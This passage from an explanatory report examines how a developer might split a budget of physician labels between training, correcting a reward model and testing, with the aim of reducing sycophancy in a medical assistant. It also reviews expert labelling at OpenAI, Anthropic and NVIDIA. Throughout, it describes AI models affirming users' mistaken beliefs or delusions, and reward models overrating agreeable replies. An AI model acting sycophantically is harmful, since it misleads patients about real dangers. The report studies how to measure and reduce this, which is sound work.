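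Ye and colleagues also show that training the model is worthwhile only if the share of the variation in experts' verdicts that it explains exceeds the share of labels used to train it. Otherwise the developer should just average the expert labels. With a budget of 1,000 labels, their method needed about half as many labels as a plain average to reach the same precision. But a small off-the-shelf model did just as well with prompting alone, so a developer with that budget might not need to train the model. Using every label for training, with none left to correct the result, gave errors three times as large as the plain average did.

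Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, reached a similar conclusion with a budget of 1,000 human responses. They used language models to predict how many calories survey participants had eaten, and tried training on between 10% and 80% of the responses. The bias was lowest at 20%. Larger training shares seemed to make the estimates more efficient, but they also had more bias and much more uncertainty.

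However, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the responses for training when the aim is the best possible model instead of an accurate average. A developer trying to reduce sycophancy wants both a better assistant and an accurate measurement, so the 20% figure applies only to the part of the budget set aside for measuring. If that part is 200 labels, 20 to 40 would be a reasonable number to try on the judge.

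Some published budgets also omit some of the labels used. Ye and colleagues fitted their curve on a separate set of 10,000 labelled reviews outside their budget, although they also found that rougher fits from a few small samples lost little precision. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for identifying species from recordings and images, found that studies almost never count the labels they use for validation. It recommends stating separate budgets for training and validation. A developer who reads that a method needs 500 labels should check whether that includes the labels used to validate it.

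### Three ways to divide 1,000 labels

The best split for the medical assistant depends on what is making it sycophantic. Training labels reduce sycophancy that comes from lay raters' general preference for agreement. Correction labels reduce sycophancy that comes from the reward model overrating one kind of reply, such as praise for stopping tablets. Test labels reduce the risk of releasing a version that has gone wrong for some other reason.

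Every number in the next table is an assumption, chosen to show how the calculation works. A point is one sycophantic reply per 100 replies to mistaken users.

| Assumed number | Rare, known error | Widespread lay bias |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from lay raters' bias, with no labels | 2 points | 40 points |
| Harm from the overrated reply, with no labels | 20 points | 2 points |
| Risk from a bad version, with no test | 4 points | 4 points |
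| Training labels needed to halve the harm from bias | 250 | 250 |
| Correction labels needed to halve the harm from the overrated reply | 100 | 100 |
| Test labels needed to halve the risk, after the first 30 | 50 | 50 |

The overrated reply is rare in the assistant's current answers, but training against the uncorrected reward model would make it common. The risk of 4 points is a 20% chance of a version that is 20 points worse than the current one. The first 30 test labels have no effect because, by assumption, the developer would release the version whatever so small a test showed. The example also leaves out the cost of blocking a good version. With A for the harm from bias and B for the harm from the overrated reply,

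expected harm = A × 2^(−T/250) + B × 2^(−C/100) + 4 × 2^(−(E − 30)/50)

where the last term stays at 4 if E is 30 or less. The value of the next label in any use is about 0.69 times the harm that remains there, divided by the number of labels needed to halve it. The best split makes those values equal.

If lay bias is widespread, the developer should use about 825 labels for training, 30 for correction and 145 for the test. That leaves 4.1 points of harm from bias, 1.6 from the overrated reply and 0.8 from the risk of a bad version. Another label in any of the three uses would remove about 0.011 points, so removing one more point would take roughly 90 labels, which would cost $3,100 to $6,800.

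When the error is rare and known, the best split is about 210 labels for training, 550 for correcting the reward model and 240 for the test. Correction gets the largest share because it targets 20 points of harm and labels reduce that harm quickly.

A developer with no trusted measurement doesn't know which of these situations it is in. If they are equally likely, the best compromise is about 585 labels for training, 270 for correction and 145 for the test, which leaves 6.7 points of harm on average. A better plan is to start with a pilot. The developer trains a disposable copy of the assistant against the uncorrected reward model, and physicians judge 100 of its randomly chosen replies to mistaken users. They should find about 42 sycophantic replies if the lay bias is widespread and 22 if the problem is the rare error. With a cutoff at 32, the developer would identify the wrong cause less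 than 2% of the time.

| What the developer knows | Pilot | Training | Correction | Final test | Expected harm | Harm with an even three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error is rare and known | 0 | 210 | 550 | 240 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| The lay bias is widespread | 0 | 825 | 30 | 145 | 6.5 | 16.1 |
| Nothing yet, and the pilot suggests a rare error | 100 | 150 | 520 | 230 | 5.2 on average | 9.5 on average |
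| Nothing yet, and the pilot suggests lay bias | 100 | 760 | 10 | 130 | 5.2 on average | 9.5 on average |

The pilot uses a tenth of the budget and reduces the expected harm from 6.7 points to 5.2, even allowing for its mistakes. Without a trusted measurement, the developer uses 23 to 33% of its labels for measurement, compared with 15 to 24% when it already knows the cause.

An even split is tolerable for the rare error, where it adds only one point of harm. For widespread bias it adds almost ten points, because 333 training labels are too few to correct a 40-point problem.

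If it took 500 training labels to halve the harm from lay bias, instead of 250, the best split for widespread bias would hardly change, at about 880 labels for training, none for correction and 120 for the test. But the remaining harm would more than double, to 15 points. That is a reason to try cheaper ways to reduce the bias, such as dropping the lay votes on mistaken-user items, before using physician labels to outweigh those votes.

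The rare error might also be much easier to fix than assumed in the table. Eight labelled notes were enough to produce a better rubric in Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiment. If 10 correction labels halved the harm, the developer could get it down to 1.5 points with only 500 labels. The other 500, which cost $17,500 to $37,500, would remove just one more point, and the developer could reasonably save them for the next version.

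When bias is widespread in the example, the best test size jumps from zero to 80 labels once the budget passes about 580. Below that, the formula assigns every label to training. If the risk from a bad version were 12 points instead of 4, testing would be worthwhile from a budget of about 180 labels. A developer rarely knows that risk well enough to justify having no test, particularly since it might discover that its estimate was too low through a bad release.

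### Deciding when to stop training

The developer won't know the halving numbers when it starts, but it can estimate them as the labels come in. *External validation of machine learning models* (Gallitto, Englert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for medical prediction studies, where researchers divide a fixed number of participants between building a model and testing it. Many use a fixed ratio, such as 80% for building and 20% for testing. If the model is weak and more data barely improves it, 20% may be too few participants to show that it works. If the model is already accurate and has stopped improving, much of the 80% is wasted.

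Their method retrains the model after every small batch, for example every 10 participants, and tracks how performance improves with more training data and how likely a test on the remaining participants is to give a clear result. Training stops when the expected improvement becomes too small or when further training would leave too few participants for the test. The researchers publish the finished model before collecting the test data, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

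A developer could do the same with physician labels. It might reserve 150 for the final test and add training labels in batches of 100, retraining the reward model after each batch. Cross-validation on the training labels can provide a rough training curve without using the reserved labels. The curve should show how closely the reward model matches physicians on new cases, but a better reward model does not guarantee a less sycophantic assistant.

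### Can one label serve two purposes?

Cross-fitting lets a developer use the same labels to improve a judge and to correct its estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method, which would work as follows with 200 labelled replies from the finished assistant:

1. The developer divides the replies at random into ten groups of 20.
2. It trains ten copies of the judge, each on nine of the groups, so that each copy leaves out a different one.
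3. Each copy scores the 20 replies it has not seen, and the developer compares those scores with the physicians' verdicts to find the average error.
4. All ten copies score the unlabelled replies. The developer averages the results and subtracts the average error.

With cross-fitting, all 200 labels help correct the estimate, and each one also helps train nine of the ten copies. Zrnic and Candès used this method to estimate Amazon deforestation with as few as 319 reliable labels. It gave narrower and more stable confidence intervals than using some labels for training and the rest for correction.

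The method is valid only if no copy scores a reply it was trained on. Otherwise, the measured error depends on the training and the correction is biased, as *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains. The usual confidence interval also relies on the copies becoming nearly identical as the number of labels grows, a condition that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states formally. Any two copies here share 160 of their 180 training labels, but a judge that is very sensitive to small changes in its training data could still fail the condition.

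Even with cross-fitting, the developer can't train the assistant on all 200 labels and then test it on the same labels. The developer could split the labels into ten groups and train ten assistants, leaving a different group out each time and testing on that group. This would measure how well the training procedure works on average, but the released assistant would be an eleventh, trained on all 200 labels, with none left to test it. Ten full training runs would probably also cost more than another 200 labels.

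Moving old test items into training is simpler. Once the developer has decided whether to release a version, it can add the 200 labels from that test to the training data for the next one. If it buys 1,000 labels for each release, it then has 1,200 to work with. However, the next test needs new cases, and the developer can compare the two versions only on the old items it keeps out of training.

Yu, Shi and Yu built this idea into training in *Actively Testing Your Model While It Learns*. Their method gives a classifier a short quiz after each round of training, then adds a small share of the quiz items to the training data. It keeps the other items and combines all the quizzes into a weighted final test. The weights correct for how the method chose the items and give more influence to the more precise quizzes. They prove that the combined estimate approaches the true error as the quizzes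 grow.

Their labels keep their value because the right answer to a classification question stays the same however often the model changes. A physician's verdict on an assistant's reply loses its value because the next version will write a different reply. The method therefore suits the reward model better than the assistant. Once physicians have said which of two fixed answers is better, the developer can check every later reward model against that judgement, as long as it kept the pair out of training.

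A developer who uses active learning can also make part of each batch random, to estimate the overall error rate. According to *Active Testing* (2021), the bias from choosing items selectively does far more harm in testing than in training. In a batch of 200 pairs, for example, the selection rule could choose 160 and the other 40 could be drawn at random from the whole pool. The developer would check the current reward model on the 40 random pairs, then retrain it on all 200.

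Forty labels give only a rough estimate. If the reward model is wrong on 20% of pairs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. That is enough to notice a fall from 40% to 20% over several rounds but not to support a release decision. If the developer instead kept the random pairs out of training in all five rounds, it would have 200 pairs to test the final reward model on, but a fifth fewer labels for training. It would still need physicians to judge the finished assistant's own replies.

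## How do developers divide expert work in practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how experts help them improve ChatGPT and Claude, but neither description gives the number of expert labels used for training or the number kept for testing. The division is clearer for NVIDIA's open dataset HelpSteer3, whose specialists labelled only training examples.

### Mental health experts at OpenAI

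In October 2025, six months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The work overlaps with sycophancy because OpenAI wanted the model to stop affirming delusional beliefs. In one example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the new model acknowledges the fear but tells them plainly that no aircraft can do that.

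OpenAI had help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of different models' responses, or advising on the general approach. OpenAI doesn't say how many clinicians did each job or how many ideal answers they wrote. It also doesn't say whether those answers were demonstrations for training or references for grading.

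The ratings are better documented. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the new model with GPT-4o. Separately, automated graders compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Responses in the expert comparison | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, according to experts | Acceptable answers according to automated graders, August to October |
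|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated results look much better, but they may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. A new model that was no better on average but failed on different cases would also have scored higher. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a mistake in the guides could have affected both.

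The experts' ratings are a more independent check, but they have gaps. OpenAI reports only the relative fall, so a 39% fall could be from 50% to about 30% or from 10% to about 6%. The experts agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians did in Lyu and colleagues' study. No one separately reported how often the model affirmed a delusion, so the figures show that responses improved in general but don't measure a fall in sycophancy.

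OpenAI tested difficult conversations because the ones it worried about are rare. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so experts reading 10,000 random messages would expect to find one. OpenAI warns that failure rates on the difficult cases do not represent ordinary use.

OpenAI seems to have relied less on experts in its work aimed directly at sycophancy. It used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5 but described no expert role in producing the score. It was consulting clinicians at the time, but on how to define and evaluate emotional dependency and distress.

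### Physicians who write the criteria

OpenAI's physicians have mostly helped with general medical questions by defining a good answer. HealthBench, a public benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A language model checks each answer against the criteria, so developers can reuse one physician's criterion to test any model. This is a very efficient use of an expert's time if the grader applies the criterion correctly.

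To check this, OpenAI had 186 of its 262 physicians do some of the grading by hand. They made 60,896 judgements, each on whether one answer met one criterion. An independent analysis, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders, so any two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. They would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, because 77% of all verdicts were that the answer met the criterion. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.38, lower than the 0.47 in Lyu and colleagues' study even though the raw agreement is higher. OpenAI's own analysis, which evidently used a stricter measure, put agreement at 55 to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the automated grader.

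Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and that removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This supports letting physicians say what information is missing, although doing so would remove only a little of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case, and the researchers could not predict it from the text.

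The researchers found that physicians tended to disagree about borderline answers, though this is partly automatic because they measured an answer's quality by the same physicians' verdicts. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, each made 82,500 decisions about the same answers. They often disagreed about plausible answers that left emergency thresholds or limits on medication implicit. Subtle sycophancy could easily look like this. If an assistant respects a patient's decision to stop her tablets and only hints at the danger, one physician may accept the answer and another reject it. This is an inference, because neither benchmark measured sycophancy.

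OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company by June 2026. At 18 to 30 minutes each, that would have taken each of the network's roughly 260 physicians six to ten hours a week for two and a half years. Many reviews were probably much quicker, perhaps judgements on a single criterion, as in HealthBench. OpenAI says it turned the feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. Medical Economics (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the feedback also helped train the model. Neither source gives separate totals for training and testing.

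In one test, OpenAI had different people write and judge answers. Physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a panel compared their answers with those of several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. The panel assessed qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication, but not whether the model gave in to mistaken users. Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI had not published the results for outside review.

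In HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for clinicians' own tasks, physicians also look for failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples come from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. The benchmark's scores, like those of OpenAI's mental health tests, therefore don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

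### Written principles and AI graders at Anthropic

Anthropic relies more on written principles, which Claude itself applies. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the best account of how this works for sycophancy. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier labelled 9% of these as sycophantic, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

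Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic started there. It found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not. It then wrote synthetic scenarios based on the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude gave two responses to each scenario, and another instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution.

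To test the new models, Anthropic gave them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model read the earlier replies as its own, which made it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and also improved in other areas. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 reduced sycophancy further, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*.

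Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. The choice of test conversations may also have helped the newer model, for the same reason as in OpenAI's automated tests. Claude models graded in both training and testing, so they could have missed the same forms of sycophancy each time.

People at Anthropic checked a small subset of the grades, using conversations that users had agreed to share. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these people were experts in the subjects discussed. That may not matter much for relationship advice, where it is hard to say who the experts would be, but it matters more for health, which made up 27% of the guidance conversations. Relationships produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, so the classifier must have found sycophancy in less than about 11% of the health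 ones. The true rate could be higher, because the classifier assessed willingness to push back, steady positions, proportionate praise and frankness. If it made the same mistake as a patient about her tablets, it would not count Claude's failure to push back as sycophancy.

For well-being evaluations, Anthropic recommends more expert involvement, including calibrating graders against expert labels, reporting how well they agree, and bringing in clinicians, particularly for cases near the pass-fail line. Its account of the guidance study doesn't report an agreement rate. Anthropic plans new evaluations for high-stakes subjects, including health and law, which would be a natural place to add one.

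Experts have a clearer role in Anthropic's work on suicide and self-harm, where they mainly advise. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis helplines, on how Claude should respond, and began working with clinicians and other experts convened by the International Association for Suicide Prevention. In Axios' *Study* (2026), the company also cites "expert-informed training", but does not give the number of experts or labels.

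### Specialist labels in HelpSteer3

NVIDIA put its specialists' work into training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons between two model responses. Just over half came from annotators with special qualifications: 4,918 from people with relevant degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 8,857 from people with software engineering experience, and 8,063 from fluent speakers of languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators worked on the whole project. Three to five people judged each comparison and briefly justified their choice. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

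The reported weighted kappa of 0.89 is very high, but the researchers calculated it after filtering the data. For each comparison they kept the three judgements that agreed most, and they discarded the comparison if even those three differed widely. The figure therefore can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's or HealthBench's. The filter could also be harmful on items where the user is mistaken. If four annotators miss a patient's error and one catches it, the filter is most likely to remove the judgement of the one who caught it.

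The results do not show clearly how much the specialists' expertise helped. A reward model trained only on the STEM comparisons scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 77.1% for one trained on almost four times as many general comparisons. On JudgeBench, which also tests picking the correct answer, it scored slightly lower, at 68.9% against 69.7%. Getting similar scores from far fewer comparisons is encouraging, but the questions differed as well as the annotators, so the result may not be due to expertise alone. The best RM-Bench score among the standard reward models, 82.4%, came from the multilingual data, whose annotators qualified through language fluency rather than subject knowledge.

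A reward model trained only on the coding specialists' comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, worse than the 59.5% from general annotators' comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect this is because they had asked the specialists to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark tests only correctness. Similarly, if physicians have to weigh warmth, clarity and safety in a single verdict, their labels could do little against sycophancy. Asking them separately whether the answer endorses the patient's mistake would avoid this.

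NVIDIA's team also used its reward models to train an assistant, which improved on three general benchmarks. None of those benchmarks measures sycophancy.

### Comparing the divisions

| Project | Who set the rules | Expert work in training | Who tested the result | Evidence about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mental health | OpenAI, with clinicians reviewing its definitions and policies | Unclear; clinicians wrote ideal answers | Automated graders, plus experts on 1,800 responses | Fewer undesired answers, with sycophancy not counted separately |
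| OpenAI, general health | Physicians wrote criteria | Physicians' feedback helped train the model; amount undisclosed | Automated graders, plus a physician panel on 3,500 responses | Better overall ratings, with no sycophancy measure |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | Anthropic, through its constitution | No expert labels described | Claude, with people checking a small subset | Rate halved on relationship advice, cause unknown |
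| HelpSteer3 | NVIDIA, through annotator guidelines | Specialists supplied 21,838 comparisons | Public benchmarks | None |

Of the three developers, Anthropic has the most direct evidence of a fall in sycophancy and describes the least expert labelling. But it was also the only one to report a sycophancy rate for the problem it was trying to fix in these projects, so the comparison doesn't show that experts are unnecessary. None of the developers compared otherwise identical models trained with and without expert labels, so their results can't show what the experts added.

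Hindustan Times also reports that Google said in April it had trained Gemini to avoid confirming users' false beliefs and to tactfully separate what a user feels from what is true. Google's statement gives the aim of the training but not who labelled or tested the answers, so it can't be placed in the table.

OpenAI is the clearest case of one group of experts doing several jobs. Its executives said the same network of physicians helps train and evaluate its health features, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Lyu and colleagues did the same on a smaller scale, with physicians both labelling comparisons and correcting rubrics.

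Reusing experts is sensible when they are scarce, and a physician who has seen hundreds of bad answers will probably write better criteria. Reusing experts is also less of a problem than reusing cases, because a model cannot directly learn a physician's verdicts on new cases. But if physicians in the network tend to accept tactful answers that understate a danger, their criteria, training labels and test ratings will all favour such answers. High agreement within the network would not reveal this shared preference. A developer could check for it by having a few outside physicians grade the same answers, much as *ClinConsensus* did with its two groups.

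### The reasons developers give

OpenAI says it involves physicians because they can define what "good" looks like in real medical situations and identify failures. This is a reason to have them write criteria as well as labels, especially because more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

Anthropic uses automated graders for privacy reasons. People had not agreed to let its staff read most of the million conversations, so human reviewers could check only those that users had shared through the feedback button. Experts such as physicians could label these shared conversations, but people who send feedback are not a random sample of users, so the classifier's error rate on their conversations might not apply to the rest.

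Wang, Zeng and colleagues chose people over AI labellers partly because a dataset labelled by a language model inherits that model's mistakes and its preference for answers like its own. Some AI companies' terms of use also restrict what others can do with such labels. They knew of no evidence on how well a language model acting as a specialist compares with a real specialist, and they point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest models. This hiring suggests that the companies still value expert labels, but it doesn't show whether the labels are worth more in training or in testing.
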